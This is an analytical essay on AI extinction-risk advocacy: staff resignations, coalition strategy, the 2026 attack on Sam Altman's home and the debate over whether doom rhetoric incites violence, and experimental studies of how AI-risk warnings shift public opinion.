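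The resignations of autumn 2026 suggest that strong language does not always silence people inside a company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", and current Anthropic researchers publicly repeated parts of his concern, according to Sharma and Monalisa's *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* The resignations also suggest that people can leave without thinking their colleagues are evil. Robert O'Callahan, who had worked on chips at Google DeepMind, resigned because he thought AI was progressing too fast, but Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that he said in his announcement that he had enjoyed the work and "loved the people".

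Alexander later suggested that worried staff who stay could bargain together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that skilled AI researchers are so hard to replace that a dozen of them threatening to leave could make a company negotiate. American labour law protects workers who act together over their working conditions, even if there are only two of them and they have no formal union. Staff at rival companies could also agree with each other to slow down, which competition law might prevent their employers from doing. This proposal treats AI workers as people with power and a conscience, and it would fail if most of them turned out to be comfortable with the AI race.

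### Critics of present harms

People who campaign against AI's present harms are more likely to complain that AI risk advocates are too close to AI companies, and rarely complain that they blame the companies too harshly. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk by the left-wing technology critic Paris Marx why activists worried about extinction had so little to do with the people protesting against data centres, the audience laughed. Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that promotes the companies' products, which is a version of the charge that extinction talk is a distraction.

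Some of the distance between the groups comes from class, wealth and geography, and advocates won't overcome it by speaking more gently about Anthropic. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for creators of AI safety content, grew up in India and told Transformer that a solution could not benefit him if "brown people don't have a voice". A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington think effective altruists "are the devil".

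Moral blame could even help here, as long as it falls on executives and their decisions. Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, describes the underlying problem as billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. A campaigner against biased algorithms could agree with that. Advocates who follow Alexander's advice and stay on good terms with the more careful companies will find it harder to form an alliance with such campaigners. The same sentence about Amodei might put off an engineer but win over a union organiser, and nobody seems to have measured how many people would react in each way.

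The critics also object on moral grounds that advocates care more about imaginary victims than real ones. An advocate who responds by calling them complacent about extinction will confirm that complaint. Supporting a particular measure against deepfakes or wage theft would be a better answer, and an advocate who already thinks the measure is right would give up little by supporting it.

### Data centre opponents and voters

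Opponents of data centres have more local power than AI risk advocates. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted 142 activist groups in 24 states. The groups usually objected because of electricity bills, water, noise and property values, which people can worry about without believing that AI will kill anyone.

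McCoy thinks advocates must join such groups because they will never match the industry's money, and that conversations about extinction among rich technologists won't bring hundreds of people to a protest. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but is willing to "take side roads", which means working with people concerned about their children or a data centre near their home. The policy commentator Anton Leicht fears that the resulting legislation would leave out extinction. He thinks the movement's best assets are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could lose both.

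Leicht's concern is reasonable, since a moratorium on data centres in Ohio might move construction to Texas and leave the race unchanged. But an alliance doesn't have to cover every issue. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it was safe. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed it. The statement accused nobody, which probably made it easier for political opponents to sign.

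Open alarm has also won some politicians over. Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Representative Greg Casar became worried about extinction directly from reading their book. After Coxon resigned, Soares went to Washington to meet one member of Congress, and about six came and asked questions such as "How much time do we have?" These meetings support Soares's claim that politicians will listen to a frightening message. They don't support Miller's, because the politicians asked about the danger, not whom to ostracise. The meetings also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, which had made the danger easier to believe.

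Voters had also become more interested in AI, although the pollster David Shor still found that it ranked only 22nd in importance out of 39 issues that autumn. Most voters don't work in the AI industry, so they have little reason to take offence when advocates criticise it. If they behave like the observers in Monin's experiments, they may admire people who quit the industry, but Feinberg's results suggest that they would turn against protesters who block their way to work.

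Some of the hostility toward advocates also has little to do with their manners. If Johnston is right about who promoted the backlash after Coxon's resignation, politer advocates would have attracted it anyway.

### How many people has MIRI put off?

Alexander has said that MIRI's manner put off some of his readers, whereas Buck Shlegeris thinks most of the people who matter to Amodei have never heard of MIRI. They were probably thinking of different people. Alexander's readers include many programmers, AI researchers and effective altruists, who have spent years watching MIRI argue with its critics, while a senator's staff or a bank's technology department has not.

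Alexander has good evidence about his own audience, which matters more than its size suggests because AI companies recruit from it. But the evidence is biased, because people who dislike MIRI's tone have a reason to complain to him, whereas people who changed careers because of Yudkowsky's essays may never tell Alexander. So MIRI's influence on recruitment could be positive overall even if every complaint is accurate. On the evidence available, Shlegeris is more likely to be right about the wider public, though the bestselling book and the meetings in Congress have made his claim less true than it would have been a few years ago.

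Researchers could answer part of this question with an experiment in which engineers and voters read the same warning about AI. Some copies would carry MIRI's name, and half would include a passage condemning AI company staff. The researchers would then ask readers whether they believed the warning and whether they would act on it, such as by raising it with a manager or writing to a legislator. Asking only whether readers liked the author would miss those who were annoyed but still persuaded.

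## Does language about extinction encourage violence?

Critics of AI risk advocates have argued that telling the public everyone may die will lead somebody to kill. In the early hours of 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had written about humanity's "impending extinction", and within two days a White House adviser had blamed "doomers".

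### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The most detailed account of the evidence is *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026). Villalobos alleges that at 3:37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw the burning device at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Nobody was hurt.

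He was also carrying a three-part document. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill" he had to lead by example. He listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. The second part was about extinction, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

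California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, for Altman and a security guard at his house. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life, according to KIOS's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026). He also faces federal charges over the explosives. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the federal prosecutor said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Some news reports omitted this condition.

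Moreno-Gama's public defender called the case "a property crime at best", while the district attorney said his writings showed he meant to murder Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 5 May, the Associated Press (2026) reported. At a hearing on 8 July, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026).

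Two days after the firebombing, someone fired a shot from a moving car outside the same house. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco home* reports that police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm. According to Transformer, the two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and police released them while the investigation continued. Liron Shapira, a podcaster and PauseAI member, called the shooting "some sort of copycat act" that week. But negligent discharge means firing a gun carelessly, so the arrests are poor evidence of a second attack on Altman.

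### His messages to PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public server on Discord, a chat service, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none contained an explicit call to violence, but that moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, until colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

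One message from December 2025 read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", according to Fortune (2026). Many campaigners could have written that sentence about a petition, and it seems sinister mainly because of what its sender allegedly did four months later.

He was more direct in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast, where he mentioned "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering a health insurance executive. He also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly of the anti-AI movement* that, according to Stop AI, he stopped posting when someone told him it would.

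Both groups have an obvious interest in how this story is told, but no public evidence suggests that either urged him on. Garry's List, a hostile political site, nevertheless called him a "PauseAI member" and the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology". "Member" overstates his connection, since the chat server he joined is open to anyone.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a report that someone associated with the group Stop AI had threatened the company's staff. Stop AI says that it removed its co-founders that year after they made "provocative statements regarding violence", and that its current leaders are committed to non-violence.

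### Who was to blame?

Two days after the attack, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite." People on X replied that AI executives had been predicting disaster too. The district attorney also criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, though she didn't say whose, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

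OpenAI staff disagreed in public. After Chris Lehane, the company's policy chief, complained of irresponsible talk, the alignment researcher Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as "doomers" and to suggesting that they shouldn't express their concerns. Wolfe softened his criticism after reading Lehane's full remarks, in which Lehane accepted that people had legitimate reasons to question AI.

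Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk. He thought it was wrong to blame the safety community, but he told The Washington Post that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing this "needs to be an active, ongoing effort". This response is more useful than blaming the whole movement or denying any connection, because it gives advocates something to do.

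### Apocalyptic language and extreme acts

*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) makes the most careful case against language about extinction. Abrams argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk, which makes them more willing to support or commit extreme acts, and that ordinary moral rules can seem to no longer apply in the last days. The Islamic State used a vision of the apocalypse to justify its brutality, and white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse have attacked people and infrastructure. Most of the alarming statements about AI that she quotes come from industry leaders, including Altman and Elon Musk.

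These precedents only partly fit. The Islamic State and the white supremacists welcomed the collapse they foresaw and recruited people to fight for it, but AI risk advocates want to prevent one. Abrams also cites Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs between 1978 and 1995, but his main complaint was that industrial society destroys freedom and dignity. Her closest example is the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths that grew out of the same online community as many AI risk advocates. Abrams says their leader came to see AI as a threat and accepted violence as a way to stop it. But the dead include a landlord, a border agent and a married couple, none of whom was building AI.

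The psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed about 3,400 people on their beliefs about the end of the world and their reactions to global threats, including unregulated AI. According to the UCI School of Social Ecology, people who thought that the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action, whereas those who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. This supports the first step of the argument, that warnings like the advocates' could make people want drastic measures.

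But one of the study's "extreme actions" was devoting 10% of America's GDP to the problem, IFLScience reports, and a person can favour that without wanting to hurt anybody. The study also didn't test how hearing a warning affects people, and those who already like drastic measures may be drawn to frightening beliefs. Explaining what tolerating a risk meant, Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who expect a utopia after the apocalypse, and think they have a part to play in it, can tolerate threats that distress others, but Moreno-Gama doesn't seem to have been tolerating a threat.

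Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans tolerate violence against officials or companies in support of their beliefs. Extinction warnings can hardly be the main cause of a trend that covers so many subjects, but they now reach an audience in which more people already think violence can be acceptable.

Reactions to the attack suggest that language about extinction does not encourage violence. Transformer found that people who knew a lot about AI quickly condemned the attack, while many outsiders on Reddit and Instagram were thrilled, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. If the extinction argument made people tolerate violence, those who had heard it most often should have been more tolerant of the attack. Insiders had their reputations to protect, and a few comments may not represent outsiders in general, but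 the celebrations looked more like hostility to billionaires than fear of superintelligence.

### How advocates answer

Advocates condemned the attack immediately. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible". PauseAI added that organised, peaceful movements give frightened people something lawful to do, and that without them desperate people would act alone with nobody to restrain them. Moreno-Gama's case fits this argument poorly, since he had found two such movements and allegedly acted alone anyway. Still, both had discouraged talk of violence, and a forum of strangers who admired Mangione probably would not have.

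The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, who now runs the AI Risk Network, a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced from a podcast on which he said people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the labs down. The centre was right to act, because "burn them down" goes beyond claiming that AI could kill everyone and recommends a crime.

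Advocates also say that a true warning doesn't become false because someone misuses it. If a newspaper correctly reports that a factory has poisoned a river, and a reader then attacks the manager, the report is still true. But the newspaper would be partly to blame for the attack if it had printed the manager's home address or called for somebody to deal with him. Abrams accepts that AI leaders must be open about the risks but asks them to avoid "doomerism". Her advice is hard to follow for someone who has concluded from the evidence that extinction is likely.

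Advocates argue that violence would also damage their cause, and experiments on protest suggest that extreme tactics usually reduce support for a movement. But Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told CNN that a radical flank can help a movement's moderates, so advocates shouldn't oppose violence on public relations grounds alone.

### From "everyone could die" to "violence is justified"

Even if AI is likely to cause extinction, it doesn't follow that attacking an AI executive is justified. That conclusion also requires that the attack would make extinction less likely, that no peaceful action would reduce the risk as much, and that private individuals are justified in killing people based on their own forecasts.

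The claim that an attack would help is very doubtful. OpenAI has thousands of employees and several strong rivals, and it would still have its models if its chief executive died. An attack could make companies more secretive, scare employees who are worried about AI away from campaigners, and give governments a reason to treat supporters of a treaty as extremists. Enormous stakes don't make the argument stronger, because they increase the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success.

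Transformer suggests that a radicalised young man might see himself as the person in the trolley problem, who can pull a lever so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of several. But unlike the person at the lever, who knows what it does, someone outside Altman's house with a bottle of petrol doesn't know whether killing Altman would speed AI up or slow it down.

There are also peaceful alternatives. Advocates have persuaded members of Congress to listen and engineers to resign. Believing that these efforts will probably fail is not a reason to expect murder to work better.

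Private conviction is not enough to permit killing either. If it were, people who sincerely believe that humanity needs advanced AI to survive a future plague would be allowed to attack PauseAI's organisers. People who are certain are often wrong, and someone having a psychotic episode is especially unlikely to notice their error.

Critics can reply that frightened people don't examine their premises. That is a better objection than the claim that a high p(doom) logically implies violence. Advocates can respond by pairing the warning with an explanation of why violence wouldn't help.

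### Yudkowsky and the airstrikes

Critics most often cite an article published three years before the attack, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down" (Time, 29 March 2023). He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and international agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other states should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

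Shapira recalls that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen took the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement was violent. After the attack on Altman, the short seller Steven Balik told Shapira that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff" and labelled him an "esoterrorist", though he also thought Yudkowsky was mostly full of hot air.

John Alioto, an AI engineer, made a more careful argument when he debated Shapira in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* He called the passage violent rhetoric that had helped to create the present moment, but said it made no sense to hold advocates culpable for other people's crimes. Shapira answered that any strictly enforced treaty needs force as a last resort, and that proposing one is a way of asking everybody to comply. He described the target as a country that violates a treaty the world has voted for.

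Alioto correctly objected that Yudkowsky hadn't written this. Yudkowsky's sentence concerns a country *outside* the agreement. A treaty normally binds only the countries that accept it, so bombing one that never signed would be an act of war, not routine enforcement. States rarely use force even against countries that have signed. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq belonged to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Shapira's version would be easier to defend if the Council authorised the force, which it can do against any country that threatens international peace.

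But the article gives no support to private violence. Yudkowsky addressed the passage to governments and proposed an airstrike on a data center only if a country defied an international ban. Many people think states should be willing to bomb an illicit nuclear weapons plant, and nobody thinks they are encouraging attacks on physicists' homes. It is therefore accurate to say that Yudkowsky advocated war in some circumstances, but "Yudkowsky called for violence" will mislead anyone who has just read about a Molotov cocktail. Shapira and Alioto discussed whether he should have written "strong deterrent" instead. That would have given opponents less to quote, but it would have hidden that he was prepared to support airstrikes.

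Nothing in Villalobos's affidavit suggests that Moreno-Gama had read the article.

### One attacker

If the allegations are true, a man who feared extinction gave that fear as a reason for trying to kill someone. But we can't tell from one case how often this happens, or whether he would have been peaceful without hearing the warnings. Millions of people have watched videos about AI catastrophe, so even if the warnings contributed, they almost never have this result. Transformer points out that the climate movement has also spent decades describing a threat to civilisation without producing a wave of attacks on oil executives.

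His lawyer's and his critics' explanations could both be right. People with psychosis often build their delusions from ideas around them, so the warnings may have influenced whom he attacked without being the reason he attacked anyone. A trial might help distinguish between these possibilities, for example by showing whether he became preoccupied with AI before or after he fell ill, and whether he had fixated on other enemies first.

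People have also turned violent over AI without mentioning extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". Abrams (2026) observes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents had loudly opposed the project and only one became violent. Researchers at Princeton had already counted at least six cases in a year in which local officials were threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. According to The National (2026), experts at an event in Washington that July blamed the speed of AI's arrival for a rise in anti-technology extremism across the political spectrum.

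Researchers could show some people a warning about extinction and others an article about job losses, then ask both groups whether violence against AI companies is ever acceptable. But this would measure attitudes, and very few people who say violence is acceptable ever commit any. Even strong evidence that extinction warnings had influenced Moreno-Gama would not show whose warnings they were, since Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

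## How do people's views change after they hear a warning?

Very few people who hear that AI could kill everyone do anything dramatic about it. Most change their opinions slightly, if at all. After a short article or a talk, people tend to rate the danger a little higher, at least for the next few minutes. Their support for regulation changes less. Few researchers have measured whether people act on these warnings, and the best evidence so far suggests that warnings about extinction prompt less action than warnings about more familiar dangers.

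Belief, support for a policy and willingness to act can easily change independently. Someone might read a warning, raise her estimate of the risk from 5% to 15%, tell a pollster that she wants a new regulator, and never sign a petition. Critics who accuse advocates of alarmism mostly care about her estimate, while campaigners care more about whether she signs.

Many of the people who run these tests are AI risk advocates, which makes the design of each study more important. Their results are still worth considering because few other people have run such tests.

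### Why a comparison group matters

Suppose people answer a survey about AI, read a warning, and then answer the survey again, and their concern rises by 12 points. A comparison group answers the same surveys but reads something unrelated in between, and its concern rises by 7 points. The warning accounts for only 5 of the 12 points.

People who read about gardening might become more worried about AI because the first survey made them think about it, because of the news, or because they guessed what the researchers were interested in. These influences also affect people who read the warning, so a researcher with no comparison group would report the full 12 points, more than twice the real effect. The researcher also has to assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise the most worried people might choose to read the warning.

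The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes a 2023 study with no comparison group. The Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read an article or watched a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's fears, and then estimated the chance again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles.

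Only minutes passed between the two estimates, so outside news can't explain the rise of 6.8 points. Participants' wish to please might explain part of it. Someone who says 10%, watches a video titled "Elon Musk LAST WARNING" and then gets the same question again can easily tell which answer the researchers expect.

The Observatory also asked people to list events that could cause extinction, and counted their awareness as higher if AI was new to the list or ranked higher after the warning. On average, about 40% met this criterion. But people's rankings vary at random, and some would have moved AI up the list after reading something unrelated. Because the Observatory counted every rise as a success and treated a fall as no change, random variation could only make the warnings look more effective.

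A more recent before-and-after study took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026, when Nate Soares of MIRI gave a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then challenged him with questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered surveys both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that nobody outside the AI companies did much to slow them down.

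*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the shift, because people chose between broad ranges and the median respondent only had to move up one range. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. The change in people's estimates depended heavily on how much they had already heard about the subject.

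| Previous familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table fits two explanations for why newcomers moved most. An advocate could say that they had the most to learn, and a sceptic could say that they knew too little to resist the talk. The table also includes only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their answers, so it can't show that expertise protects people from alarm.

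Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, and his audience had chosen to attend a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the matched results overstate the talk's effect. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may also have felt pressure to report higher estimates, though the survey was anonymous.

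### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Some researchers survey people only after a warning, asking whether it made them more concerned. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, an advocate, describes testing four short texts about AI risk on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. After reading one text each, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson concluded that public opinion on AI risk was very easy to influence.

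These figures are almost certainly too high. People are bad at remembering how worried they were five minutes ago, so they guess, and someone who has just read an alarming text will naturally guess that it had an effect. "More concerned" is also the polite answer, and a person who was already very worried may choose it to say that the subject is serious.

The answer options in Wilson's study made the problem worse. Participants could say that they were less concerned, equally concerned, or slightly, moderately or much more concerned, so three of the five options counted as a success. The 27% who chose "slightly more" may include people who weren't sure and took it as a safe middle option.

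At Harvard, where people gave estimates before and after, only 33% raised theirs. The audiences and warnings were very different, and the broad ranges at Harvard would have hidden small changes. Still, it would be surprising if a three-minute survey that included some reading had changed minds at more than twice the rate of an hour with Soares.

Wilson's study was better suited to comparing the four texts with each other, because any inflation should have affected all of them. A story about people gradually losing control of AI scored highest, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

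### Experiments with fear, hope and no warning

For a dissertation, Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, ran a better test. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the danger, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

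The frightening article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave the danger the highest rating on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who read nothing. They were also a third as likely as people who read nothing to give the lowest rating. But readers found the frightening article less credible than the other two, which limited its effect.

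All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. An automatic summary posted under Johanna's results nevertheless states that hope creates greater support for regulation. Johanna's own, more careful explanation is that fear went with more support for regulation, but so did the belief that regulation would work, and the hopeful article did more to encourage that belief.

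The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Both the frightening and the hopeful articles slightly increased how likely people said they were to look for information or talk about the risks in the next six months.

Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical methods. She also used only one article for each emotion, so another difference between the articles might explain the results, as a member of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out. Johanna's explanation based on feelings is weaker than her comparison of the articles because she could randomly assign which article people read, but not how afraid they felt. The study received money from Lightspeed Grants, which funds work on existential risk.

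Researchers at Georgia State University, who had no obvious stake in the argument over extinction, ran the largest of these experiments on full-length articles and published it in *Science Communication* in 2025. In May 2024 they surveyed about 3,000 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits or its risks, and the comparison group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

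On a seven-point scale, the article about risks lowered people's support for developing AI by 0.67 points, while the article about benefits raised it by only 0.24. The risks article also lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by an average of 0.80 points, but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21. The benefits article did not significantly reduce support for regulation.

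These effects are respectable for a few minutes' reading, but the warning was mostly about topics such as surveillance, classrooms and mistakes by machines. An article about extinction may not work as well. An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021) came closer, with a single sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Among people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read neither a warning nor praise.

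The Georgia State experiment also had a weakness that random assignment didn't fix. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the comparison group had no article to read. The remaining readers may therefore have been more patient or more interested in AI than the comparison group. The warning also made its readers slightly more inclined to think that science replaces old problems with new ones, which advocates might not want because they rely on the authority of scientists.

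None of this shows how long the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, too, measured opinions immediately after people had read the headlines about extinction. Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) report that in studies where chatbots talked to people about climate change, the effects faded within weeks. If the same is true of AI, advocates may have to persuade the same people again after a couple of months.

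### Jobs, children and the end of the world

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which warnings people find most compelling, rather than whether a warning works at all. In October 2025 they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

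Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, known as maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score. On average, participants saw each message about three times, alongside different messages.

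Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. Scores for the messages about children also varied least, so their wording mattered less. Existential risk scored lowest overall. The abstract's description of it as the worst theme "across all demographics" is an exaggeration, because it came last or second-last in most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

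The result can help anyone choosing between these themes, but it can't show that extinction messages fail, because Trippenbach and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether anybody's views changed. One theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people keener to act.

Two of the four researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, and all four want stronger policies against catastrophic risk. They recommend campaigning on everyday harms, hoping that the resulting laws, such as requirements for testing and independent audits, will also help prevent a catastrophe. They admit that campaigns might instead lead to shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. The finding suits their strategy but is unwelcome to groups that campaign mainly on extinction.

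They suggest three reasons why warnings about extinction do badly. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast a process can accelerate, and they have no personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. But in a footnote they credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with affecting opinion and policy. They say this was because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If that's right, people can respond to a story about mass death as long as it seems real, which is evidence for the third reason and against the first.

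A British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. The Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then combined several measures of their willingness to act into an index. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a forum post by a technology founder, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

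This is the strongest evidence that extinction is a poor subject for a mass campaign, because each participant read about only one harm and could then take a real action. But an index shows the order of the topics more clearly than the size of the differences between them. A score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act, or that readers of the extinction text signed a seventh as often as readers of the environmental one.

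The groups were probably fairly small as well. The lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, planned for eight groups. If the trial kept to that, each had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about six percentage points in petition signing could easily be chance. The result must have disappointed AI safety campaigners, but the lab's researchers are sympathetic to them. The proposal says the lab wanted to give campaigners evidence they could use immediately.

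The message about jobs did much better in the American test than in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include environmental harm, so jobs faced weaker competition. In their focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but seldom thought of it as political, and often felt that it was up to them to retrain. This suggests another explanation, that such people might well pick the message about jobs from a list but not sign the petition.

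Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. This doesn't show that making people angrier would lead them to act, because the lab randomly assigned topics rather than emotions, and people who get angry about AI may be more likely to sign petitions anyway. The forum post strongly favours public pressure but warns that stirring up outrage can lead to indefensible acts.

### Why the studies disagree

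Two studies of extinction warnings can both be right even though a campaigner could cite one, Johanna, to show that the warnings work and the other, Trippenbach and colleagues, to show that they don't. The studies asked different questions. Suppose that an article about extinction raises concern by 5 points and an article about jobs raises it by 9. An experiment that compares the extinction article with no article will show an increase in concern, but when people have to choose between the two articles, extinction will rank below jobs.

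The warnings also differed greatly in length. Bingaman's participants received a sentence, Johanna's received a page, and the audience at Harvard spent more than an hour with an author and his critic. An extinction scenario needs more explanation than a lost job does, so a test of one-line messages may put it at a particular disadvantage.

People also don't always know what will move them. Extinction Rebellion, the climate protest group, helped run a field trial with more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. Some saw advertisements urging them to attend a local climate event, and others saw a polite invitation. *Tell don't ask* (Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, 2026) found that the messages people said would motivate them were not the ones that worked. This is a problem for any test that asks people to pick the message most likely to make them act.

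Changing people's minds may not reliably change what they do. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 people, researchers had chatbots try to persuade participants on various subjects. The chatbots raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that success in changing attitudes was correlated with success in changing behaviour. So even a genuine seven-point rise in p(doom) is weak evidence that anybody will join PauseAI.

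As evidence from outside the laboratory, the forum post on the British trial compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is not very fair, because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a protest, and the people in Pennsylvania had a specific project that they could stop.

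### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Advocates often point out that the people building AI are afraid of it themselves. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that this argument persuades only some people. The American message-testing firm held focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script about AI as they listened. In the July script, they heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

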